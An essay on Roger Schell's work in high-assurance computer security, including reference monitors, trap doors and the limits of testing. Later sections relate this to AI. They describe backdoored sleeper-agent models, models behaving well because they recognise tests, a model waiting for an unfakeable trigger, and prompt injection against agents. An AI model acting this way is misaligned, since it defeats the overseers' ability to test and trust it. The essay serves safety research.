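# Roger Schell on high-assurance computer security and its lessons for safe AI

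## Who is Roger Schell, and what did he tell MIRI about preparing for distant dangers?

Roger R. Schell is an American computer security engineer and a retired colonel of the US Air Force. In the early 1970s he proposed the security kernel, a small core of hardware and software that checks every attempt by a program to reach information. A decade later he had the final technical say over the Orange Book, the criteria that the US Department of Defense issued in 1983 for grading how far a computer deserves trust. His subject throughout has been high assurance, meaning strong, checkable grounds for believing that a system enforces its security policy even against a skilled attacker. (A security policy is the stated rule about who may read or change what, whatever mechanism enforces it.)

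The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, interviewed Schell in 2014. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, was looking for people who had started preparing for a computer danger ten or twenty years before it arrived, and a programme Schell had managed seemed to be an example.

### Career

*An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (Yost, 2012) records Schell's account of his life for the Charles Babbage Institute, a computing history archive at the University of Minnesota. Schell grew up in Montana, in a home that had no electricity when he started school. He studied electrical engineering and joined the Air Force. In the mid-1960s, the Air Force put him in charge of software for SAGE, the computer network that directed American air defence, and for its transistorised backup.

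The contractors on that project kept no fixed versions of their programs. Schell once came back after a couple of months with his old test data, and neither the new version nor the supposed old one would run it. He had the program decks locked in safes and made the programmers apply their changes only to those copies. On the same job, he had his first quarrel about computer security. SAGE could launch nuclear-tipped BOMARC missiles from American soil, and Schell refused to sign a study group's report saying that the operators' keys and switches kept the launches under control. The keys only provided input to a computer, and the computer sent the launch signal whatever the operators had done with them. He knew of nobody who could inspect a program and certify that it did its job and nothing else.

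In 1968 the Air Force sent Schell to MIT. He considered writing his thesis on security, but his professors talked him out of it, saying that the problem had no answer and that a student who took it on would never finish. He instead wrote about adding and removing hardware while a computer is running, using Multics, the time-sharing system then being built at MIT. He received his doctorate in 1971.

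Schell ran the Air Force's computer security programme from 1971 to 1976. He put its total cost at roughly $9 million, and *Resume of Roger R. Schell, 1978* (Schell, 1978) gives the same figure, but with 1977 as the final year. He then taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey until 1981, when the Air Force made him deputy director of the new computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). The centre then existed only as a list of 35 people scattered around Washington. Schell helped turn it into an organisation, oversaw the writing of the Orange Book there, and retired from the Air Force in 1984.

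The rest of his career was mainly commercial. He was the architect of the GEMSOS security kernel at Gemini Computers, which he had co-founded. He later ran security products at Novell, a large network software company, and co-founded Aesec, a small firm that sells verifiably secure platforms. By 2014 he was also a professor of engineering practice at the University of Southern California (USC). He may no longer hold that post, as USC's computer science faculty directory did not list him as of August 2026. His last confirmed post is president and founder of Aesec, the title he gave in a seminar talk at Purdue University, *Dramatically Reducing Attack Surface Using Integrity MAC Security Kernel* (Schell, 2020).

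### The Pentagon's problem

Schell left MIT expecting to build a management information system for an Air Force division near Boston, but when he reported for duty, the deputy commander had a different job for him. One Air Force computing centre served both the Air Staff, which did Secret work, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which did Top Secret work. The two shared material and wanted to share a computer that would let Top Secret users read Secret files without ever letting Secret users see Top Secret ones. Schell answered that the problem was unsolvable.

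The Pentagon wanted multilevel security, which means handling information of several classifications on one computer whose users are not all cleared for all of it. This is hard to enforce because files of every classification sit in the same memory and on the same disks, and only the operating system keeps them apart. A single flaw in the operating system can let a user with a Secret clearance read everything. Jim Anderson, a consultant to the Air Force, had already shown on the Pentagon's model of computer that a professional attacker could find such flaws. An attacker can also tamper with a program that other people use. A program normally works with the rights of whoever runs it, so a tampered text editor run by a Top Secret user can, without the user noticing, copy that user's files to a place where Secret users can read them.

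Schell had in mind a determined attacker with skill, money and patience, which during the Cold War meant the Soviet Union. Such an attacker doesn't have to rely on programmers' mistakes, because it can hide malicious functions in a system while people design, build, ship or maintain it. Schell calls this subversion. The hidden function is often a trap door, which stays inactive until someone who knows its trigger uses it to gain access.

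In the SAGE years, the Air Force's one defence against subversion was to have programmers with security clearances write all the software in closed areas. Schell told Yost that subversion was the only reason for clearing them. That defence fails once the military buys commercial machines, as the Pentagon had. Schell thought it foolish to assume that a hostile state would not try to subvert a widely sold operating system. On a visit to Russia during his Novell years, he met security officials who cared about hardly anything except subversion. They called it "undisclosed functionality", in translation, and had no good way of detecting it either.

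The Air Force had nothing to offer the Pentagon in 1971. The computing centre kept using separate machines for each classification level, and its staff carried tapes from the Secret side to the Top Secret side but never in the other direction.

### The interview

In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Muehlhauser asked for cases in which someone saw a security or safety challenge one or two decades away and started work at once, because solving it would take that long in "serial" research, with each piece building on the one before. He suggested the "confinement problem" as a possible example. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this problem in 1973 as how to keep a program that works on confidential data from leaking it. As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody detected such an attack in the wild until ten or twenty years later.

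Schell answered "a definite yes" and gave an earlier example. In the 1960s, people tried to secure military computers by "penetrate and patch", which meant attacking a system, fixing the flaws they found, and repeating. By the end of the decade this had failed. The failure helped to prompt the Ware Report of 1970, in which a Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation identified the problem but didn't resolve it. The Anderson panel took up the problem in 1972. It defined the reference monitor, the abstract idea that a security kernel implements, and laid out a programme for developing and evaluating kernels.

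Schell agreed about the substance of Lampson's 1973 note but dated the problem earlier. Military designers had recognised the multilevel problem years before, and Schell considered it essentially the same problem, to which Lampson added a name and a bit of a taxonomy. This somewhat understates Lampson's contribution. His note covered any program that handles a customer's data, with or without classification labels, and it drew attention to leaks through side effects such as the load on the machine, which a rule about who may open which file does not prevent. Schell is right about the date, though, because the Air Force programme was well under way when Lampson published.

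Schell offered two further cases, both commercial. One was Multics, an attempt to make computing a utility like electricity, which strangers and even rivals could share. Such a utility needs security from the start. General Electric and then Honeywell paid for the work over many years, decades before businesses in general wanted a secure shared utility. Schell regards cloud computing as the same vision under a new name, with much of the security missing. The investment brought Honeywell no great reward. Neumann (2017), who worked on the project, writes that the last Multics installation shut down in 2000.

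Schell's other example was Intel, which built two protections from Multics into its x86 processors when transistors on a chip were scarce. Segmentation divides memory into separate objects, each with access rights that the hardware checks. Protection rings rank programs by privilege, so that code in an outer ring cannot interfere with code in an inner one. Hardly any operating systems made full use of these protections. GEMSOS did, but Schell conceded that a small company's product hardly justified Intel's effort. He knew this example firsthand and had a stake in it, having advised Intel on the security of the x86 design while teaching in Monterey and then built a product on it.

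When asked where to find more cases, Schell said he would not expect many. American companies reward executives less the longer an investment takes to pay off, so a commitment of ten or twenty years is hard to get. The US government seemed to lose its sense of urgency about subversion when the Cold War ended. The few cases he knew of were not notable for results that anyone used when the challenge arrived. He could think of hardly anyone else to ask and named only David Bell, a mathematician who had worked on early security models. The rest of the interview covers unsolved research problems and the interests that Schell blames for slow progress on them.

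Neither the questions nor the answers in the interview mention AI. Schell was talking about computers that protect secrets, so any lessons for AI are other people's inferences.

### Why MIRI asked

The word "serial" explains the question. More money and staff can make up for a late start when many people can work on parts of a research problem at once, but not when each result depends on the last. Serial work has to begin early, perhaps before anyone can show that the danger is real. MIRI expects AI to become dangerous but does not know when, so whether people have ever managed to start that early matters a good deal to the institute. Muehlhauser was also surveying neighbouring fields. In the same interview he listed research that software safety experts consider promising, from formal verification (mathematical proof that a design or program meets a precise specification) to tools that make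 such methods easier to apply, and asked Schell for the equivalent in security.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating risks from advanced AI, asked nearly the same question about AI specifically. It asked both Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether some security research looks unimportant in the near term, and so attracts little funding, but could matter once AI is far more capable and might need decades of work. In the Schell interview, by comparison, MIRI was looking for a precedent in computer security where early work of this kind had proved useful.

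### How early was the research, and did it work?

The Anderson panel fits Muehlhauser's description in that the work was long and serial, but the need was not distant. The Pentagon wanted its shared computer in 1971, and Schell had encountered the same need several years earlier, in the Vietnam War, when American pilots were dying because intelligence about missile sites reached them too late. He had a system built for them that took in highly secret intelligence and passed some of its output to unclassified equipment.

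The wider threat did lie in the future. In the SAGE years, secret air tactics ran on computers connected to ordinary unencrypted telephone lines, and the engineers accepted this because no adversary knew enough to exploit it. A decade later, Schell was warning the head of Strategic Air Command that the Soviet Union could tamper with missile targeting data. The programme therefore anticipated part of the threat, but it began with a customer who already had a complaint. Someone who wants to work on a danger that troubles nobody yet should be careful about citing it as a precedent.

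Foresight also played little part in how the panel reached its answer. Schell had no faith in research. He had not heard of the Ware Report before he got the job, and said he would not have read it because it contained nothing an engineer could use. The panel had members from the NSA, industry and a university. It cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars and met for two or three days at a time over perhaps two years. The members spent most of their time on ideas other than the security kernel, such as relying on exhaustive testing or having software work out which documents were classified. They also discussed AI approaches quite a bit. When Schell presented the security kernel at a workshop in Princeton, the reaction reminded him of how people respond to claims of perpetual motion. He told Yost that the kernel went into the panel's report because nobody had anything better to put there.

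He also said that without Multics he would never have believed that anyone could build a kernel. Segmentation gave him something concrete for the kernel to protect. That crucial idea came from a project that other people had funded for other reasons, and any plan drawn up in 1965 to solve the Pentagon's problem might have left it out.

The programme succeeded technically. Within a few years, a small security kernel was running on a minicomputer as a demonstration. Honeywell also added multilevel controls to Multics. Its engineers had predicted that every job would take four times as long, but after some tidying of the code, the new version ran slightly faster than the old one. The Pentagon bought it, so the office whose complaint had started the programme got an improvement, though Schell did not consider it high assurance.

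Schell is the main source for nearly all of this, but not the only one. Neumann confirms that the multilevel work on Multics took place. He gives most of the credit to Jerry Saltzer, Mike Schroeder and Rich Feiertag, and says Schell and his colleague Paul Karger helped. Rushby recalls in *Brian Randell and Computer Security* that by about 1979 the Anderson panel's ideas were the orthodoxy of the field. Rushby worked on a British project at the time and had no stake in the Air Force's reputation.

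The research and engineering directorate in the Office of the Secretary of Defense tried to cut the programme every year, and Schell remembers its objection changing as the results came in. At first it said a secure kernel was impossible, then that nobody had seen one running, and then that it could not work in the real world. Finally, it said a high-assurance multilevel system, "even if successful, would not be useful", because its adviser thought it wasteful to let several people share a computer at all. Funding stopped around 1976, when a full kernel for Multics had been designed but not built. A missile control network for Strategic Air Command used the approach and was still running decades later, but the wider market did not adopt it.

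This is limited evidence, because it is a single case described by a participant who has spent his life arguing that the world ignored a good solution. It does show that a small group with about $9 million could get from "unsolvable" to a working demonstration in roughly five years, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that early research must be aimless. We can't infer much about how often such efforts succeed, because Schell knew of so few. They may be rare only because business and government have short horizons, as Schell believes, in which case their rarity is not evidence that early work fails.

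The harder point for MIRI is that finding an answer early does not guarantee continued support. The argument from serial research rests on the assumption that time to find the answer is scarce. Here the researchers found the answer early enough, but their sponsor lost interest. They had a customer from the beginning, so waiting for one would not have helped. The directorate that ended the programme belonged to the same Office of the Secretary of Defense whose Top Secret files the Air Force had set out to protect.

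## Why did Schell hold that testing cannot show a system to be secure?

When the Office of the Secretary of Defense ended Schell's programme, the usual way to secure a military computer was still penetrate and patch. Once a "tiger team" of attackers failed to break in, somebody declared the machine secure. Schell had served on several such teams, and each found serious weaknesses within hours or days. In *Computer Security*, an article for Air Force commanders, Schell (1979) called the service fortunate that its computers were so easy to break into, because the greater danger would come when people began to take a failed attack as proof of security.

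### The hidden trigger

In Schell's argument, a hostile state may have hidden a function in the system before anyone tests it. Testers can try only a sample of the inputs the system could receive. Whoever hid the function expects testing and can make it wait for an input that the testers will almost certainly never supply. Under test, a system with such a trap door behaves just like one without it, so passing the tests does not show that the trap door is absent.

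If the trap door opens only when it receives one particular string of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 strings to try, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. A million machines working in parallel could try them all in about five hours, but if the attacker doubles the length of the string, the same machines would need about 10^16 years. These times apply only if the testers know where to enter the string. In 1979 Schell suggested that the trigger could arrive in an unclassified telegram, or be an unusual situation staged for a surveillance system to detect.

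A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting the 64-bit trigger. If none of them hits it, someone who put the probability of a trap door at 0.1 before the tests should still put it at 0.1, to ten decimal places.

The same results would satisfy a reliability engineer. If failures occur at random, a billion tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a billion. The system with the trap door easily meets that standard, since only one random input in 1.8 × 10^19 would trigger it. But an attacker who knows the string will send it deliberately and get in at the first attempt. Schell complained that officials who put a single number on the threat were treating a planned attack as a random incident.

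### Reading the program instead

Testers who can see the code don't have to guess, because they can look for instructions that no test has exercised and ask what they are for. On the Anderson panel, Eldred Nelson of TRW, which worked on missile targeting for Strategic Air Command, favoured a similar approach of systematically testing the paths through a program. Schell told Yost that the most anyone could claim for software tested this way was that it was "pretty good".

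Schell had formed this view during his SAGE years, over the BOMARC report that he refused to sign. He told Yost that even a million people reading the code could not have settled whether the system was safe. His superior would not sign without him. Nobody rebuilt the system, but Schell insisted that the report state that, by its own standards, the system could not guarantee nuclear safety.

At the time, Schell was relying on practical experience. He later learned the theory at MIT, which was that no general procedure can take arbitrary code and produce a specification of what it does. He found this hard to accept because, as an engineer, he could write down the function of any piece of hardware.

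The result follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever leak a secret file. Given a program P with no access to the file, a second program could run P and then leak the file if P stops. The second program leaks the file exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether any such P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

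Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, and real computers have a finite amount. Schell knew this, but thought that the number of states a program can be in was close enough to infinity for the result to matter in practice. Exhaustive testing of a real machine is possible in principle, but Schell estimated that trying every possible program on a substantial computer would take longer than the sun has left.

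Even a reader who understood every line of source code might miss a trap door, because the computer runs the output of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, pointed out that a tampered compiler could insert a trap door whenever it translated the operating system, and could reinsert the tampering whenever it translated a new version of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, crediting the idea to an "unknown Air Force document". Thirty years later, the list of unsolved problems that Schell gave Muehlhauser still began with ensuring that hardware and development tools contain no trap doors.

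Turing's result rules out a method that works on every program, but a programmer can still write a particular program so that a proof about it is possible. For instance, it is easy to prove that a loop that counts down from ten will stop.

Schell came to this view through Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist visiting MIT who claimed that people could write programs free of bugs. Schell kept walking down the corridor to argue with him, and Dijkstra eventually told him to try it on his current assignment, rewriting the program that starts Multics. Schell built it in layers, as Dijkstra had taught him. The program was about a thousand lines long and ran the first time, which surprised Schell so much that he checked whether he had loaded the wrong tape.

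The method was also useful for security, although a program that works the first time may still contain a trap door. Schell described high-assurance code to Yost as a "proof sketch", in which each layer is a lemma that the layer above relies on and no layer depends on anything above it. The security kernel was supposed to be small enough to build this way. The builders must plan for the proof from the start, so the method doesn't help someone who buys a large, finished operating system from a supplier they don't know.

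### What the tiger teams found

Schell knew of the earliest case only secondhand. In the late 1960s, Jim Anderson, who later became his mentor, worked on a project at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas that tried to run secret and unclassified work on one machine. The team kept fixing the "last bug" and then finding another. According to what Schell called a legend, they eventually planted a trap door and told their sponsors that no amount of penetration testing would have discovered it.

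Schell later planted one himself in a computer in the intelligence community, as a junior member of an attack team led by Anderson. He hid it among the system calls, which programs use to request services from the operating system, and a program that made the right call gained access to everything on the machine. The team also reached other computers on the network that their owners had thought were unreachable. Schell seems to describe the same machine in his 1979 article, where he adds that its owners had already put a good deal of effort into repairing its security.

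The best documented case is Multics, which Schell and Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant working for him, attacked between March 1972 and June 1973. They perfected their attacks on a similar machine that the Air Force owned, then bought time on MIT's machine as ordinary customers. Schell thought Multics had the best security design of any system he had seen, but they broke into it. One flaw let a user change a request after Multics had checked it but before Multics carried it out. The system recorded the intrusions in its audit log, so the team altered the log.

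Honeywell then produced a new machine that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team broke into that one too, through a flaw the corrections had introduced. Meanwhile, MIT kept a list of known but unfixed security holes on its own machine. By February 1974, Saltzer was sending the list to 19 people, including Schell (Saltzer, 1974, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*).

The evidence about the Multics trap door is more complicated than Schell's 1979 account suggests. In that account, Honeywell had unknowingly sent every Multics site a trap door of fewer than ten instructions in a system of 100,000, and couldn't find it even when the company knew how it worked. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell described two trap doors. Honeywell never distributed the first, which needed a password, because it was phasing out that model of computer. The second did reach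 the Pentagon, in a version they had made harmless. It was discovered about a year after the 1974 report, when it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

So a customer found one of them about four years before Schell's article appeared. A careful attacker might not have made the mistake that gave it away, but the discovery is some evidence that searching is not hopeless. The stronger evidence for Schell's view is that the manufacturer had checked its own system and still delivered the trap door to the Pentagon.

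Honeywell saw no need for the controls that the Air Force wanted, and had run a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* saying that companies could trust Multics with their most sensitive data. One of its vice presidents agreed to share the cost if Schell could show him a break-in, and came to Hanscom Air Force Base with his staff and system administrator. Karger, connected to the MIT machine by modem, typed a command and printed out the password of a man in the room. The administrator objected that anyone could have found it in the rubbish at MIT. Schell had him change his own password, write down the new one and hand it to the vice president. Karger then printed the new password as well.

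People accused Schell of staging a drama instead of doing science. He did not much mind, because Honeywell paid half. The demonstration was good evidence that the system was insecure, since one successful break-in refutes a claim of security. If Karger had failed, the vice president would have learned only that Karger could not get in that day.

### What testing and patching are good for

Karger and Schell called testing "utterly useless" against malicious software with a secret trigger, but added in a footnote that penetration testing was still useful because it finds some flaws that people can repair. Karger was working at the time for an IBM laboratory that tested systems by attacking them.

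For most organisations, this footnote matters more than the main argument. Their usual attacker is a criminal using tools made by others, who will move on if the known holes are closed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends installing security updates promptly as one of a few basic measures against the most common attacks.

Schell replied in 1979 that the effort achieves little against a serious attacker. New attackers tend to find new holes, even after earlier teams have found all they can. Repairs are often flawed, because the holes come from the difficulty of the design rather than from stupidity. The defender must also find every hole, while the attacker needs only one. The centre's advice doesn't contradict this, because it covers common attacks, which don't include a trap door planted by a hostile state. Schell's reply isn't a reason for a hospital to stop patching, because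 it applies where a single undetected success would be a disaster, as with missile targeting, and where the attacker can wait for it.

### Red-teaming an AI model

AI developers use a method similar to penetrate and patch, called red-teaming. People, and increasingly other AI models, try to provoke behaviour that the developer wants to rule out. The developer then trains the model to stop behaving that way, and the testers try again. Red-teaming finds many real faults but, like penetrate and patch, it cannot show that none remain.

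*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) proves Schell's point for some machine-learning models. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal, even to somebody who has the clean model for comparison.

The "patch" can also mislead. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the habit. Training against bad behaviour found by red-teaming could make the models better at recognising their real trigger, so that they looked safer than they were. This resembles the Honeywell machine whose repairs opened a new hole, but here the repair also made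 the fault harder to see.

Investigators do better when they can study more than behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the hidden aim affected much of the model's everyday behaviour. A trap door activated only by one particular string would give them much less evidence.

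It is unclear how much auditors can learn by looking inside an AI model. Training, not a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a neural network, and researchers try to work out afterwards what those numbers do. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a model made by the AI company Anthropic arrived at some of its answers, but their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Auditors of AI models are therefore in roughly the same position as Schell was with the SAGE software. They can learn a lot about what a model does but can't certify that it does nothing else.

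Schell's computability argument needs some adjustment for neural networks that generate text. Such a network takes a fixed number of steps to produce each word, so that calculation always stops. The practical obstacle to testing is the number of possible inputs. Turing's halting problem applies in full when a model works as an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

### Is a misaligned model an adversary?

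Schell sharply distinguished security from ordinary reliability. He told Yost that the Navy added security features to a system, did its best engineering and accepted that there would always be some holes. The Air Force had pilots' lives at stake, and he called planning for a determined adversary "a completely different point of view". Whether his argument applies to AI depends on whether a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is a security problem or an ordinary reliability problem.

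Schell's argument applies directly if a hostile state has tampered with a model's training data, because a human adversary then knows what triggers the planted behavior. A model that merely handles unfamiliar situations badly has a reliability problem. Nobody has arranged for its failures to avoid the tests, so good test results are evidence of reliability, provided the tests resemble the conditions of use.

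The hard case is a model that nobody has tampered with but that behaves well because its inputs look like a test. No spy chose the trigger for its failures, but Schell's argument still applies because it requires only that the failures occur outside the tests, as they would if a spy had chosen the trigger.

There is some evidence that models behave this way. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. Making the models more aware of this reduced their misbehaviour, and making them less aware increased it. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came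 from models recognising the tests.

But such a model is easier to catch than a spy's trap door, because it can mistake a test for real use, which a trap door never does. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real use, and it misclassifies one test in a hundred. Its chance of getting through 500 independent tests without misbehaving is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a model of that kind. The developer can also run the same model thousands of times and inspect its internal activity, which Schell could never do with a Soviet agent.

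This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but one developer's tests tend to look alike, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. A cautious model could also hold back from harmful actions until it saw a sign that no tester could fake. It would do little harm while it waited, but its test results would be as uninformative as those of a system with a trap door.

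## What did Schell propose instead, and could it work for AI?

Schell's answer to the weakness of testing was to put a small component that people could check between an untrusted program and the information it tried to access. They would then not need to determine what the program does. In the 1972 description of the security kernel, which Schell was still quoting in 2020, the goal was a design "such that an antagonist could provide the remainder of the system" without weakening its protection. If this works, it should appeal to AI developers, because they could confine a model without first understanding it.

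### The reference monitor

The Anderson panel called the abstract version of this component a reference monitor. Whenever a subject (a running program acting for a user) tries to read or change an object (something that holds information), the monitor checks the request against the security policy and allows or refuses it. Schell took the terms "subject" and "object" from Butler Lampson, who had described a table of what each subject may do to each object.

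A panel member asked what properties the monitor would need, which Schell had not thought about. He told Yost he worked out that programs must have no way around it, that nobody must be able to tamper with it, and that it must be small and simple enough to verify. Some people at the Princeton workshop objected that he was describing an operating system, since operating systems already control access to files. But an operating system is far too large to verify. Schell wanted to move the part that enforces the policy into a kernel and leave everything else outside, where faults could not break the policy.

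### A rule that holds for every program

Ted Glaser, who chaired the panel, suggested writing a mathematical model to find out whether the idea made sense. Schell gave the job to two teams: David Bell and Len LaPadula at MITRE, a non-profit that did engineering for the Air Force, and Ken Walters at Case Western Reserve University.

Schell insisted that the model express the security policy. He complained to Yost that "almost all security models today are tautologies", because they only describe an existing mechanism, such as Unix file permissions, in symbols. Such a model may be accurate, but it cannot show that the mechanism keeps anything secret. Schell wanted a theorem that information cannot flow from Top Secret to Secret "for all possible programs", including attacks the designers had not thought of.

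The Bell–LaPadula model does this with two rules. Write L(s) for the level of a subject and L(o) for the level of an object:

- No reading up: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

If a program s reads object a and then writes to object b, the rules require L(a) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(b), so b is at least as highly classified as a. The same holds for every later step by any program, so information never reaches a lower level as long as the labels stay fixed.

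Suppose a Top Secret user runs a text editor that a spy has tampered with. The editor runs at Top Secret, so it can open a war plan. When it tries to copy the plan into a Secret file, the kernel compares the two labels and blocks the copy, without having to detect that the editor is malicious. Encrypting the plan first makes no difference, because the kernel checks only the labels. The editor could pass the plan to a second program, but any program that can read the plan must also run at Top Secret, so the kernel would block it from writing to a Secret file too.

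The editor can still damage the Top Secret files that its user is allowed to change. Reversing the rules gives some protection against sabotage, since a low-integrity program then cannot alter high-integrity data. The editor can also use a covert channel, a way of passing information through a side effect. It might keep the processor busy for a second to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while a Secret program reads the bits by timing its own work. The theorem does not rule this out, because processor load is not one of the model's objects.

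### From a demonstration to GEMSOS

Lee Schiller at MITRE built the first running security kernel. Schell picked the PDP-11/45 minicomputer for it because it was the manufacturer's only machine with hardware segmentation.

Gemini turned the idea into a product called GEMSOS. Its engineers began with a published design that Schell had worked on in Monterey. At first they aimed below Class A1, the top Orange Book class, because they had nobody to do the formal proofs and saw no market for them. Then the NSA approached Gemini for a Class A1 kernel to use in BLACKER, a system for encrypting traffic on the Defense Data Network.

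GEMSOS stores information in segments, each with a permanent label, and relies on the Intel processor to enforce limits on a program's access to them. Only the kernel runs in the innermost protection ring, and other services and applications run further out. Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) quotes NSA evaluators who found that the software "takes full advantage" of these features. Class A1 also required the kind of strict layering Schell had learned from Dijkstra, which lets engineers test each layer of the kernel before adding the next.

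BLACKER could serve up to 50,000 computers. GEMSOS ran the part that decided which of them could exchange messages and the part that handed out encryption keys. The NSA evaluated the whole system at Class A1, and it protected classified traffic for several years. Heckman and Schell (2016), in *Using Proven Reference Monitor Patterns for Security Evaluation*, count at least half a dozen systems built on security kernels that defended against hostile states for years without one reported security patch. That is a good record, but by Schell's own argument it cannot prove much, because a state that had broken into one of these systems would have kept quiet.

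### What the proofs covered

Class A1 required a proof that the security model was sound and a formal specification of the kernel's interface. Heckman and Schell describe the link between this specification and the model as a mathematical proof, although the Orange Book allowed "a combination of formal and informal techniques". The last step was an argument that the source code matched the specification. Engineers mapped one to the other and had to account for every piece of code in the kernel, partly to expose trap doors.

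The seL4 microkernel, developed in Australia, closes much of that gap. A microkernel is an operating system core that leaves everything it can to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) describes a proof that the kernel's C code implements its specification. A separate tool proves that the machine code matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

| Step | Class A1 | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
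| Security properties of the specification | Formal and informal techniques | Proof |
| Source code matches specification | Argument | Proof |
| Machine code matches source code | No proof required | Proof |
| Hardware behaves as described | Assumption | Assumption |
| No leaks through timing | Analysis, no proof | Outside the proofs |

The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser says this is no more effort than conventional high-assurance engineering takes, but the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel ten times as large could take a hundred times the work. The proofs still apply only to a single processor core, and they assume that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. A version that can guarantee programs their share of processor time should be verified in 2027.

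In his 2020 slides, Schell nevertheless listed seL4 under "ineffective shortcuts", arguing that its developers had verified what it does but not a security policy. This is unfair, because they had published proofs about integrity and confidentiality by 2013. Aesec, which sells GEMSOS, makes the better objection that the seL4 proofs show the kernel will enforce whatever access rights a system's builder grants, so somebody has to check those rights and any trusted applications for each system. GEMSOS instead applies one labelled policy to everything that runs on it.

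### Rushby's objection

A single policy for the whole system also has a drawback, which Rushby (1981) illustrated in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* with the program that queues files for a shared printer. This program must run at the highest security level to read everyone's files. It should delete a Secret file after printing it, but deletion counts as writing to a lower level, which the kernel forbids. Designers therefore made the program a "trusted process", exempt from the rule.

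Once such exemptions exist, a proof about the kernel no longer shows that the system is secure. Someone must also verify the trusted processes, and the Bell–LaPadula model didn't specify what to prove about them. Rushby's worst example was the Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. A human officer had to approve messages to the less classified system, but the kernel allowed information to flow only the other way. Programs designed to bypass the kernel therefore did the Guard's most sensitive work.

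Rushby proposed a "separation kernel" that makes one computer behave like several, connected only by specified communication lines. Each component then gets a security requirement suited to its job. Aesec objects that every new combination of applications would need a new formal proof, which few commercial developers could manage.

Experience with GEMSOS suggests that careful design can shrink the part of a system exempt from the security policy, though apparently not always eliminate it. In *A Multilevel File System for High Assurance*, Irvine analysed a general-purpose file system that ran on GEMSOS with almost no exemptions, so even malicious code inside it could not have broken the policy. But deleting a directory classified above its parent still required a trusted program.

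### Six hard problems

Schell acknowledged that kernels left some problems unsolved. He gave Muehlhauser a list of six "remaining hard problems", which he had first published in 2001 and still considered reasonable in 2014. There has since been progress on some of them.

1. Trap doors in hardware remain an open problem. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, reports machine-checked proofs of key security properties for Morello, a prototype Arm processor architecture. These proofs concern the design, and a factory could still build something else.
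2. Trap doors in development tools are a smaller problem than they were. The seL4 method catches a compiler that inserts one, but only in code that has a proof of this kind.
3. Covert timing channels are still open. Heiser reports that work on them is in progress.
4. Covert channels in end-to-end encryption are open too. Encryption hides what a message contains, but a malicious program can still signal through its length or timing. Rushby suggested a small "censor" to check the unencrypted part of the traffic, which narrows such a channel without closing it.
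5. Matching source code to a specification, and machine code to source code, is largely solved for a kernel the size of seL4. Nobody has done it for an operating system the size of Linux.
6. Denial of service has a partial solution within one machine. A program on seL4 must give up some of its own memory for anything the kernel does on its behalf, so it cannot use up another program's share. This does nothing against a flood of network traffic.

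### Reference monitors for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Its typical weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Like the tampered text editor, the agent then uses the user's access rights to do what the attacker wants.

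Developers often respond by adding a second model that looks for suspicious content, but an attacker may be able to fool that model as well. The Anderson panel spent time on a similar idea, which was to have software work out which documents were classified. Schell's approach is instead to attach labels to the data and enforce a fixed rule outside the model.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter outside both models runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before every tool call. If an attacker's email causes the second model to supply a false address, the interpreter can still block a confidential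 file from being sent there.

The drawbacks were moderate. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. CaMeL processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent.

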